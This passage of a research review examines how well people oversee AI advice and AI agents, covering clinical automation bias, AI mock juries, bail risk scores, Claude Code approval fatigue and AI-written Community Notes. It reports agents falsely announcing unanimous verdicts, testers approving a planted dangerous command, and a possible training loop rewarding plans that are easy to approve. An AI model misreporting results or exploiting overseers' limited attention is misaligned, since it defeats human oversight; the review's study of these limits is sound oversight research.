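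Sánchez suggests that image prompts seem to help more because they are easier to check. A doctor can check a marked spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would also help explain why the executive might catch a wrong sum in the agents' budget but miss a wrong assumption about demand.

Whether an AI helps on balance depends on how often it is wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compares people's readings of medical images before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. If those two effects stayed constant, the AI would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong less than 74% of the time:

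13.4 × (1 − e) = 4.8 × e, so e = 13.4 / 18.2 ≈ 0.74

Students gained 13.0 points from right advice and lost 9.6 from wrong advice, so they would break even if about 58% of the advice were wrong. The break-even point depends on the task, because in the heart-sound trial participants did worse than people working unaided when the error rate was only 40%. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary scan.

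### Does experience protect clinicians?

The strongest result in favour of experience comes from *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026). Twenty radiology residents, doctors training to be specialists, read 15 invented breast-imaging reports. Each report came with an AI's estimate of cancer risk, which either agreed with two radiologists' judgement or was badly wrong. The residents then recommended what to do next.

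| Residents | Right recommendation, AI right | Right recommendation, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First to third year | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Fourth and fifth year | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the AI gave a correct risk estimate for patients with cancer, the junior residents recommended the right next step in 92% of cases. This fell to 48% when the AI gave a low risk. Even with a correct estimate, the juniors put the findings in the right BI-RADS group in only 44% of cancer cases, so some of them probably took the recommendation from the AI without understanding why it was right.

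Fourth-year residents are unlikely to be better at resisting bad advice than Dratsch's radiologists with more than 15 years of experience, whose accuracy fell by 37 points. The difference in results probably comes from the task. The radiologists had to interpret the images themselves, while the residents read a written description in which someone had already decided what the image showed. A resident who knew the classification rules could check the AI's estimate against that description.

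In the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference to the results. Experience may therefore protect clinicians mainly when it helps them check the advice, and it helps less with this when the evidence is ambiguous. This conclusion draws on very different studies, and some of the groups were tiny (five very experienced radiologists in one, ten senior residents in another).

The executive's years in management are probably less useful than knowledge of the particular point in dispute. She may easily reject a bad forecast for a region she used to run but accept equally bad advice from the legal agent.

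### Error rate, time pressure and prior trust

More frequent errors do more damage in total, but they may also be easier to notice. The clinical trials can't separate these effects well. Schlicker and colleagues varied the error rate, but always from good to bad, so participants saw the worst advice after the AI had earned their trust. Giving half of them the bad block first would have shown how much the order mattered. Dratsch and colleagues used a single error rate. An AI that makes one mistake in 200 cases would cause fewer wrong diagnoses than theirs, but doctors might be more likely to follow it when it is wrong.

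The evidence that time pressure increases automation bias is weaker than its reputation suggests. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* states that high workload and time constraints make this bias more likely, and van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, attributes a similar finding to reviews from 2025. Both papers summarise other people's research. None of the trials described here randomly gave some clinicians less time than others.

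Cusacovich and colleagues checked whether the assistant helped less when a doctor had seen more patients in the previous two hours. The estimate suggested that it did, but this could be chance, and the estimate was for overall accuracy, not resistance to wrong suggestions. Time pressure could plausibly have a large effect on an executive with one round left to object, but these trials don't show how large.

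The effect of prior trust is just as hard to isolate. Dratsch's readers saw ten right suggestions before the first wrong one, and Schlicker's participants heard that the AI was 96% accurate. Neither experiment had a comparison group with less reason to trust the system. In the breast-imaging study, the senior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 5 out of 5 when the estimate was right and 1 when it was wrong. The juniors' medians were 4 and 3. But the residents rated each estimate after reading the case, so the seniors' low ratings may just mean they had spotted the mistake.

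In one experiment in Sánchez's review, physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and it lowered their accuracy by a similar amount. This casts doubt on the idea that doctors follow wrong AI advice because they trust machines more than people. Telling them to be wary of AI may therefore address only part of the problem, since they might follow a mistaken colleague just as readily.

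### Tumour boards and panels of AI agents

A hospital tumour board is a close human equivalent of the executive's meeting. Specialists in surgery, radiology, pathology and other fields discuss a cancer patient and agree on a treatment. Researchers have brought AI into these meetings in several ways, but none of these studies measures how joining a discussion with several AI agents affects a clinician's own judgement.

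*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* describes systems that replace human specialists with virtual ones, which deliberate and settle on a treatment. It calls their accuracy comparable to that of human teams. That accuracy is for the system's answer alone, since the discussion includes no clinician whose view could change.

Other studies add one AI to a human board. *Chat GPT Performance in Multi-Disciplinary Boards* studied ChatGPT alongside a real tumour board in Turkey that discussed 100 patients. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, teams at four hospitals held simulated conferences about colorectal cancer, some with a model's estimate of each patient's surgical risk and some without. This second study collected the clinicians' opinions of the tool, so it can't show whether the risk estimate made their decisions better or worse.

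A trial that filled the gap would record each clinician's diagnosis before she read the agents' discussion and after she took part in it, and would include a group of clinicians who worked alone. It would also plant the same error in one agent's contribution for some clinicians and in every agent's for others. If only one agent made the mistake, the others might expose it, as an opponent can in a debate. If they all made it, the clinician would face unanimous wrong advice, which no clinical trial described here has tested.

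## What is known about AI juries and AI advice in court?

"AI jury" can mean AI agents acting as the jurors, human judges or jurors taking advice from an AI, or people and AI agents deliberating together to reach a joint verdict. Only joint deliberation resembles the executive's meeting, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on a legal verdict. The evidence on AI advice is much better, because researchers have run randomised trials with real judges.

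### Three chatbots acquit a teenager

On 24 October 2025, law students at the University of North Carolina argued a mock robbery case before three chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The fictional defendant, Henry Justus, was a 17-year-old Black student. Another student had demanded money from a white boy while Justus stood nearby, and the prosecution argued that Justus had helped by standing behind the victim and staring at him. The organisers converted the live testimony to text and fed it to the chatbots, which deliberated over several rounds.

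According to UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025), ChatGPT at first leaned towards conviction, partly because the victim had identified the defendant, Justus, immediately and consistently. Claude argued for acquittal, and Grok described itself as torn. After the discussion, ChatGPT concluded that the evidence did not clearly show whether Justus had shared the intent to rob, and all three voted not guilty. Joseph Kennedy, the law professor who designed and presided over the mock trial, based it on a juvenile case in which he had represented the defendant. The judge in that case convicted quickly, and an appeals court upheld the conviction.

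The demonstration shows that chatbots can follow a short trial and give legal reasons for a verdict. It can't show that they judged better than the real judge, because nobody has independently established which verdict was right. The chatbots also judged a different case from the judge's, which a defence lawyer had adapted and students argued. They received it only as text, although the prosecution's argument depended on how threatening Justus looked.

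A single run also doesn't show how often the same chatbots would acquit. Language models often change an answer when asked again, so ChatGPT may have switched without being persuaded by the other two. Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher who discussed the verdict afterwards, noticed that some of the models called themselves undecided while reporting confidence of around 0.55. A juror who is only 55% sure of guilt should acquit, so the models may not have understood the standard of proof they were applying.

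### Language models and human mock jurors

Larger studies compare models with people on the same evidence. In *LLMs as Jurors*, Sun, Zappalà and colleagues (2025) used three 2024 models, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to repeat an earlier experiment on human mock jurors. The models read an eight-page transcript of a sexual assault trial, rated the probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and gave a verdict. The transcript's 24 versions varied the defendant's race and occupation, the number of accusers and the delay before the report. Each model judged each version 32 times, giving 2,304 responses in total.

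The models rated guilt slightly more likely than people had, averaging 64 compared with 59, but they voted guilty only 21% of the time, compared with 49% for people. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, people convicted when their rating passed about 60, and the models only when it passed about 70.

The models' ratings also varied less, with standard deviations from 2.7 for Claude to 11.8 for o1, compared with 22 to 32 among people. Sun and colleagues interpret this as greater consistency, but giving one model the same transcript 32 times is more like questioning one person 32 times than questioning 32 people.

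The models leaned the same way as human mock jurors on the defendant's race and the number of accusers. The models' odds of a guilty verdict were about 1.6 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, and 18 times as high with five accusers as with one, although five accusers are arguably real evidence. A model's leaning could also depend on the format of the question. The models were somewhat more likely to convict a dentist than a landscaper when they judged one transcript at a time, but o1 rated the landscaper as more likely to be guilty when it compared the two side by side.

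Newer models don't reliably reproduce human jurors' judgments either. *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror* (Harrington and Stillwell, 2026) had hundreds of people rate how incriminating four pieces of evidence were on a ten-point scale, then had models answer as jurors with the same demographic profiles. The average error was 2.52 points for GPT-4.1, 2.93 for Gemini 2.5 and 3.36 for Claude Sonnet 4. People differed from their group's average by 2.03 points, so always answering with that average would have been more accurate than using any of the three models. Claude rated the evidence 2.34 points weaker than people did, while Gemini rated it 0.81 points stronger, so a court's choice of model would affect how strict its jurors were.

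Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors with different backgrounds and politics, and decided each case with and without a statement from the defendant. For most models, the verdict was equally severe with and without the statement in 70% to 80% of comparisons. The statement made verdicts harsher on average for 15 of the 20 models, but many of the changes may be random. With GPT-5.5, verdicts were milder with the statement in 8.8% of comparisons and harsher in 9.0%, about what two runs of an unstable model would produce without any statement.

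### Twelve agents who could not agree

The simulated jurors in those studies decided alone, but the ones in *12 Angry AI Agents* (Ersoz, 2026) argued with each other. The experiment recreates Sidney Lumet's 1957 film *12 Angry Men*, in which one juror gradually persuades the eleven others to acquit a boy accused of killing his father. Twelve agents each played one of the film's jurors and voted every twelve turns. If three votes in a row brought no change, the program declared a hung jury. Ersoz ran GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout three times each under three sets of instructions.

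Seventeen of the 18 runs ended in a hung jury. The dissenter argued for reasonable doubt in every run, but the other jurors rarely changed their votes. GPT-4o juries averaged about one changed vote per run under all three sets of instructions. Llama juries averaged two, but six when the instructions told jurors to weigh all the evidence and update on sound arguments. The only verdict was an acquittal by a Llama jury whose members had no assigned starting votes.

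Some agents, mostly Llama models, also announced a unanimous verdict while the jury was still divided, and a few then wrote "THE END". A person who joined such a discussion late would need to see the actual votes, because an agent might make them up.

Ersoz attributes GPT-4o's rigidity to heavier training on human feedback, but a comparison of two models that differ in many other ways can't establish this. The role descriptions could explain many of the hung juries. One juror is described as "absolutely certain the boy is guilty", and another as a bigot with no interest in the evidence. An agent that plays either role well won't change its vote. The North Carolina chatbots seem to have had no such roles, and they agreed within a few rounds. Whether AI jurors agree may therefore depend more on their instructions than on the case.

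The dissenter in these runs was also an AI agent. A person might do better, since the agents in Triem's court debates gave slightly more weight to an opinion labelled as human than to each other's. Nobody has tested a human dissenter with this jury.

### Judges who see a risk score

Many American judges receive an algorithm's advice when they decide whether to release someone before trial. One such algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, is a fixed formula, much simpler than a language model. It uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation to either release the person without paying cash or impose stricter conditions such as cash bail.

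Working out whether this advice helps is difficult because a judge's decision hides part of the answer. If a judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the person would have stayed out of trouble without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, get around this by showing the score to the judge in a random half of cases. Both halves then contain, on average, the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. An error is either releasing someone who gets rearrested or requiring bail from someone who would not have been, so

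change in errors = change in (released and rearrested) − change in (released and not rearrested)

Suppose that without the score, the judge releases 750 people per 1,000 cases, and 150 of them are rearrested. With the score, she releases 770, and 155 are rearrested. She mistakenly releases 5 more people, but she releases 15 more who are not rearrested and would otherwise have faced unnecessary bail. She therefore makes 10 fewer errors overall, and we can calculate this without knowing what the people given bail would have done if released.

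Ben-Michael and colleagues applied this method to 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from written files without a hearing. The table gives the share of all cases in which the judge departed from the recommendation, calculated from the papers' counts and percentages.

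| Trial | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score | Usual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 30.1% | 24.5% | The recommendation was stricter |
| Utah | 57.7% | 51.7% | The judge was stricter |

In both places, judges who saw the score departed from the recommendation less often, by about six percentage points. Seeing it made them stricter in some cases and more lenient in others, depending on which way the recommendation differed from their habits. Most of the disagreement remained. When the recommendation was to release, Utah judges required cash bail in about 72% of cases if they saw the recommendation, compared with 80% if they didn't.

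In Dane County, seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Following the score automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail. Automatically following Llama 3, an older language model, would also have been worse for the same reason, although the model received only the facts behind the score, while the judge also held a hearing. Even the best rule the researchers found for when to show the score would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point. The data were interim and came from one county.

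Imai and colleagues argue that whether decisions improved in Utah depends on how one weighs the harms. A risk score treats two people alike if both have a 40% risk of rearrest when released, even though bail might prevent a crime by one and make no difference to the other. Their proposed "triage score" would also account for what bail would change. The more harm one attributes to cash bail itself, the stronger the case for showing Utah's judges the risk score, since seeing it led them to impose less cash bail. For some other weightings, the data are inconclusive.

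Judges might depart from a score because they know something it leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail decisions in one American city, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, so a general right to override will help or harm depending on who uses it. These findings don't contradict the Dane County result, because the places, methods and possibly the quality of the algorithms differed.

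*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that adding a bail recommendation changed judges' decisions even when the predicted risk stayed the same. But all these judges received a fixed recommendation they couldn't question, so the trials were very different from a live discussion among agents.

### Advice with the evidence attached

AI advice in court can work better when the reviewer can check it quickly. When a person doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a court may grant a default judgment to the company suing if the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments granted by a Los Angeles court and found that 4% had defects that should have stopped the court from granting them.

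The researchers then had 66 law students review such cases, some with a language-model assistant that linked each recommendation to quotations or tables in the case file. With the assistant, accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher and reviewing each requirement took about 26% less time. Students sometimes accepted wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but they caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

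Students with the assistant were at least slightly more accurate than the assistant alone or unaided students on six of the seven legal requirements, though their advantage over the assistant wasn't statistically significant. They could look up a payment date in seconds, but a judge has no way to look up whether someone will commit a crime next year. The students also had ten minutes per case, while court staff have about four, so staff might check less. The students saw only one assistant's finished answers and had no discussion to join.

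There is no comparable evidence on human jurors who take AI advice on a verdict. The closest comes from Liu and colleagues' detective-story debates, but each reader judged alone.

### What a mixed jury trial would have to measure

In the closest experiment to a mixed human-AI jury, Carro and colleagues put one person in a chat with two language models. The panel discussed technical questions and did not have to reach a joint verdict.

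To measure accuracy, an experiment would need a case whose answer the experimenters know, such as a staged theft that jurors learn about only from witnesses. Every juror, human or AI, would privately record a verdict and a confidence rating before and after the discussion. Comparing these private records with the jury's joint verdict would show which people gave in publicly but kept their doubts.

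In some juries, a coin flip would decide which verdict the agents argued for, as in Anthropic's trial with data analysts. In others, human actors would make the same arguments, to test whether it matters that the speakers are AI. In a third group, the agents would be free to change their votes, to show how the people influence them. All-human juries would provide the baseline for accuracy and the share of hung juries.

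The number of participants required may explain why nobody has done this. Each jury counts as roughly one observation, so researchers would need about 170 juries per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the conviction rate from 50% to 35%. With nine people and three agents per jury, that is about 1,500 people per condition.

### The legal arguments

Jurors deliberate in private so that they can speak freely, and they must rely only on the evidence and the judge's instructions. An article in the National Law Review warns that a juror who consults a chatbot may receive invented statutes or cases that no lawyer can challenge. The court may also struggle to find out which chatbot the juror used and what it told her. An official AI juror would be easier to check because the court could log every word, but the log would also include what the human jurors said. A court could seal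 the log and open it only on appeal, but the jurors would still lose some of their freedom to speak.

Another objection is that a jury should consist of the defendant's peers. Before the North Carolina trial, the defence moved to dismiss the case, arguing that the Constitution guarantees an "impartial and human jury". Kennedy denied the motion under an imaginary statute from 2035, so the ruling has no bearing on real law. Eisha Jain, a law professor on the panel afterwards, argued that jurors should draw on their own lives, such as how they made decisions at 15. A model has never had to live with a decision it made at that age, although it can describe being 15. If a jury exists so that the community can judge one of its members, more accurate models wouldn't answer this objection.

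Juries also act as a check on the government. If they think a prosecution is unjust, they can acquit a defendant even when the evidence shows guilt, which lawyers call jury nullification. Jain doubts that AI jurors would consider this. Researchers could test her prediction, but if AI jurors were willing to acquit in such cases, that would raise the question of who had trained them to disregard the law, and in which cases.

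Public accountability doesn't guarantee good use of AI advice either. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have wanted a recommendation to point to if something went wrong. A human juror could use an AI member's opinion in the same way.

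The best argument for AI jurors is consistency. Two defendants with the same evidence against them should get the same verdict, and human juries can't guarantee that. But if every court used the same model, its bias would affect every defendant in the same way, and a unanimous vote by twelve copies would offer little more protection than a single vote.

Kennedy points out that most American defendants accept a plea bargain instead of going to trial, so the fair comparison may be between an AI jury and no jury. He still opposes AI jurors in criminal cases because he thinks people need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. Lynn suggests in *From Brainstorming to Juror?* that AI might be more useful in plea negotiations and settlements. A defendant can refuse an offer but not a verdict, so a bad AI prediction would do less damage there, unless she has no lawyer and treats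 the prediction as certain.

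## Can people moderate and fact-check AI agents at working speed?

A person can check only a small fraction of what several AI agents write as they write it. But she can verify the few claims that matter most, stop an agent that is going wrong, or rule on cases that software flags for her. People have done each of these in deployed systems, though mostly with one agent at a time.

### How much can one person check?

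Suppose the executive's three agents take turns for ten minutes. Every 20 seconds, one of them posts a 200-word message containing five factual claims. That makes 30 messages, 6,000 words and 150 claims. At 150 words per minute, she needs 40 minutes to read it all. If checking one claim takes two minutes, checking all 150 takes another five hours.

Even if she reads nothing else and spends the whole ten minutes checking, the share of claims she can verify is

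share checked = 1 / (claims per minute × minutes per check) = 1 / (15 × 2) ≈ 3.3%

That is five claims. If the three agents wrote at the same time instead of taking turns, the share would fall to about 1.1%. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this oversight saturation and notes that activity compounds with the number of agents.

Which five claims she picks matters more than how fast she works. If three of the 150 are wrong and she picks at random, she has about a 10% chance of checking any of them. If only ten claims affect the recommendation and she knows which ten, she can check half of them. An argument map like BoardroomAI's could show her which ten, provided it has no missing links.

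The agents could also wait for her, but then the ten-minute discussion would take nearly six hours. Waiting is more practical when people have less to check. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which an AI mediator drafts a statement of a group's common ground in seconds, a task that takes human mediators several minutes. The mediator then waits while people rank the drafts and criticise the winner. A full round takes about 15 minutes.

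### Slowing the agents down

*Ethics Training Agents* (Seo, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that puts three students into a live text discussion with three GPT-4o agents and an AI facilitator. In early tests, students were uncomfortable when the agents suddenly posted a lot of text, and they found long messages a burden to read. To set a pace that people could follow, the developers capped each message at 150 characters, split it into short speech bubbles and added delays. A delay based on human typing speed felt too slow, so they based it on a reading speed of 150 words per minute, which gave a 30-word message a delay of 12 seconds.

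Some of the 45 students in the main study still found the AI too fast and used the facilitator's summaries to catch up. The summaries help only if they are accurate, and in an early version they left out ideas that people had raised and included others that nobody had. The developers changed the method so that the program compared ideas one at a time, but someone who reads only the summary can't notice such a mistake.

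Students also complained that the agents gave opinions without explaining them. The 150-character cap may be part of the reason, since it leaves little room for explanation. Shorter messages are easier to read, but they can give a fact-checker less to check. The study measured students' awareness of ethical issues, so it doesn't show whether slower agents help people catch mistakes.

### Approving one action at a time

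Another way to save a person's time is to let the agent work and ask her only before it acts. Coding agents often ask before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the drawback as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

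An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it allowed. If the check and the testers had both reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point.

Fatigue can explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why most testers approved the command even early on. They were working in a test environment and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, since it published the results to explain why the automated check would become the default.

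In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. The contrast suggests that people think harder about a plan than about a single command, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The executive may likewise think carefully about a launch plan after quickly approving 50 requests to look up a figure.

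### Does overseeing agents wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. This position paper presents no new data, and its claims have very different kinds of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| People who approve many prompts stop paying attention | Accounts from users and developers; Anthropic's experiment also fits |
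| Long use of AI weakens skills and critical thinking | Studies of AI use in general, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model |
| Experienced developers take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents | Research in which developers trusted an agent's plan as a guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
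| The more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in | An argument that Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983, extended to agents |
| Careless approvals train later models to produce work that is easy to approve | Argument only |

Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from people who use AI to do a task, and overseeing AI may affect skills differently. A person who reviews agents' forecasts still practises judging them, unlike someone who stops practising writing because a model writes her essays. A direct test would follow reviewers for months and compare their unaided work with that of people who had kept doing the task themselves. Distinguishing skill loss from fatigue matters because a break can relieve fatigue but won't restore a lost skill.

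The last claim in the table describes a feedback loop. Developers often train models on people's reactions. If they treat every approval as a success, a tired reviewer's approval of a fluent but poor plan counts as much as a careful reviewer's approval of a good one. Training could then favour confident plans that are easy to skim, which would make later reviewers even less careful. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, and it could happen without any developer intending it.

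### Why fewer approvals can mean more interruptions

People who use coding agents a lot tend to stop approving each action. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and the share grows with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Anthropic's report *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. These interruptions count as interjections by people doing their own work, but the agent they interrupt usually works alone.

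The two trends are compatible because a user who approves each action can stop a mistake by refusing the action, without having to interrupt. Suppose an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 turns and the user notices eight of them. With approvals switched on, she refuses six at the prompt and interrupts twice. With approvals off, she has to interrupt all eight times, which is four times as often, even though she catches the same number of mistakes.

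The rise from 5% to 9% is therefore weak evidence that experienced users supervise more closely. They may also set harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. The Decoder interprets the same figures to mean that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

Relying on interruptions also means the user has to notice the problem herself, whereas a prompt would at least have drawn her attention to the action. She has to stay alert for longer, too. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that, in the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. Claude Code asked for approval by default when Anthropic collected these data. In August 2026 the company made the automated check the default for individual subscribers and teams, so interruptions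 are probably now a larger part of how people supervise it.

### AI writes the fact-checks and people rate them

The largest test of human fact-checking at AI speed is Community Notes, a programme on the social network X. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. Since September 2025, AI accounts have also been able to write notes, but only people can rate them. The raters judge finished notes and don't join a discussion among agents, but the case is still relevant because a limited number of people have to judge a large and growing amount of AI writing.

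X doesn't simply average the ratings, because one political side could then push its favourite notes through. A rating counts as 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". A statistical model predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*:

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is how generous the rater generally is. The product fᵤ × fₙ is the part of the rating due to the fit between the rater's viewpoint and the note's slant. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score after viewpoint is factored out. The program infers viewpoints from how people have rated other notes. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that on X these viewpoints closely match the political left and right.

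In an invented example, 80 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters have +1. The baseline is 0.3, and nobody is especially generous. Every left-leaning rater finds the first note helpful and every right-leaning rater finds it unhelpful. The second note gets "helpful" from 80% of each side and "not helpful" from the rest. Both notes average 0.8. For the first note, the model has to satisfy

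0.3 + iₙ − fₙ = 1 and 0.3 + iₙ + fₙ = 0

so fₙ is −0.5 and the helpfulness score is only 0.2. The second note has no slant, so its score is 0.5. If the threshold for publication is 0.4, X shows only the second note to everyone.

The real calculation also pulls every score towards zero, so a note needs enough ratings to overcome that pull before it can be published. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by people who work on the programme, puts the effective minimum at ten ratings.

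### How well have AI-written notes done?

AI accounts wrote 11% of the published Community Notes on X in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of them, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

Two studies reached opposite results on whether X published AI or human notes more often. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* covers every note over seven months. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts.

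| Study | AI notes published | Human notes published |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute, all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker, same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. X gave AI writers only posts that users had already flagged, while people could write about anything. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study did twice as well as human notes in general. The AI writer also had to wait for the flags, so on posts with both kinds of note, about two-thirds of the human notes came first. AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and having fewer ratings lowered the AI notes' scores.

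Li and Bakker therefore also compared individual ratings, which depend less on timing. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This is good evidence that AI can write notes that people like as much as human ones. But quality depends on who builds the AI writer, as Columbia Journalism Review points out. Among notes that got a clear verdict, R Street Institute found success rates above 86% for the seven busiest AI accounts and below 50% for two others.

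### The raters are the bottleneck

Writing notes faster does little to speed up human review. In R Street Institute's data, the median time from submission to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 for human notes. ISD's *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) reports a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a published note, although most people see a post in its first hours.

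X's AI system, the Community Writer, is designed to use little of the raters' time. In June 2026 its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The software discarded most of them as unlikely to lead to a published note, drafted notes for many of the rest and rejected most of its drafts. It submitted notes on 8,981 posts, about 1.3% of the feed, and X published notes on 946 of those. The system also deletes a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts the note will fail. Across all feeds, it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of published ones, while its notes received 22% of all ratings.

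This saves human attention by letting software filter what people see. In the largest feed, the first filter discarded about a quarter of the posts on which a person had written a successful note. Human writers choose their own posts, so they can still cover those the software skips. Of the posts with a published note, 30% had no AI note.

A high rating shows that people who usually disagree both found a note helpful, but a false but plausible note could also earn one. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that was before AI writers joined. One of the Community Writer's models has since been trained on what raters found helpful. This is close to the feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, because human approval is both the test and the training target. The published results show that the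 notes gain approval efficiently, but not whether they have become more accurate.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a newer feature, Collaborative Notes, in which an AI drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. This is closer to an interjection than rating alone, because people comment while the text can still change. The scoring program needs at least five ratings before it can run, so the pace still depends on how quickly volunteers respond.

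### Moderators who respond to AI flags

Moderating a discussion means managing how it runs, which doesn't require checking every claim. On the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, a few people can moderate many groups at once. The platform hosts spoken discussions in groups of 8 to 15 people, with software managing the agenda and the queue of speakers (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026, *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*). One event in 2022 had 7,863 participants in 890 rooms over four sessions, too many for a small team to listen to everyone.

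The software handles possible abuse in four steps:

1. It transcribes each speaker live.
2. It flags a remark if a word filter picks it up or an AI model's toxicity score passes a threshold.
3. It polls the other participants in the room about the remark.
4. It sends the flag and the poll result to a human supervisor, who decides whether to step in.

The supervisor can read the transcript or enter the room unseen. She can send the speaker a private message, mute them for a while or remove them. Participants can also report each other, which can help her catch what the software misses. If she relied on the automatic flags alone, she could easily make errors of omission, as the students in Skitka's flight simulator did.

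A randomised trial in Finland compared discussions on this platform, without a human moderator in the room, to discussions led by human moderators online and in person. People's opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three formats. This supports automating the management of turns and topics, but the trial didn't test whether the flags catch abuse or whether supervisors respond well to them.

The participants are also all human, and they speak one at a time for up to 45 seconds by default. A moderator of AI agents would need different flags. In the launch case, more useful flags would show that an agent had cited no source, was still planning for 100 million, or had announced an agreement the votes didn't support. The platform deliberately doesn't correct false statements, so its flags aren't a model for fact-checking. Its poll would also be hard to copy, because agents asked about another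 agent's doubtful claim might make the same mistake.

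## Which designs keep the human's judgement independent?

The safeguard researchers have tested most is having the person answer before she sees the AI's advice. It helps in some experiments and not in others. Reading the evidence before the AI's summary of it also has some support. Most of the other designs recommended for groups of agents are still proposals.

| Design | In the launch case | Tests with people |
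|---|---|---|
| Answer first | The executive writes down her preferred plan before reading the agents' plans | Several, with mixed results |
| Hidden votes | The system shows the agents' votes only after she has cast hers | Indirect evidence only |
| Devil's advocate | One agent argues against the plan the others favour | Tested in groups of people, with mixed results |
| Independence cues | A label states that all three agents run on one model and read the same sales file | None |
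| Pauses | The discussion stops when the agents converge quickly | Fixed waits and set questions, with a single AI |
| Fewer requests | The agents ask her only about conflicts they can't settle | A calculation from existing answers |
| Evidence first | She reads the sales file before the agents' summary | One experiment on product reviews |

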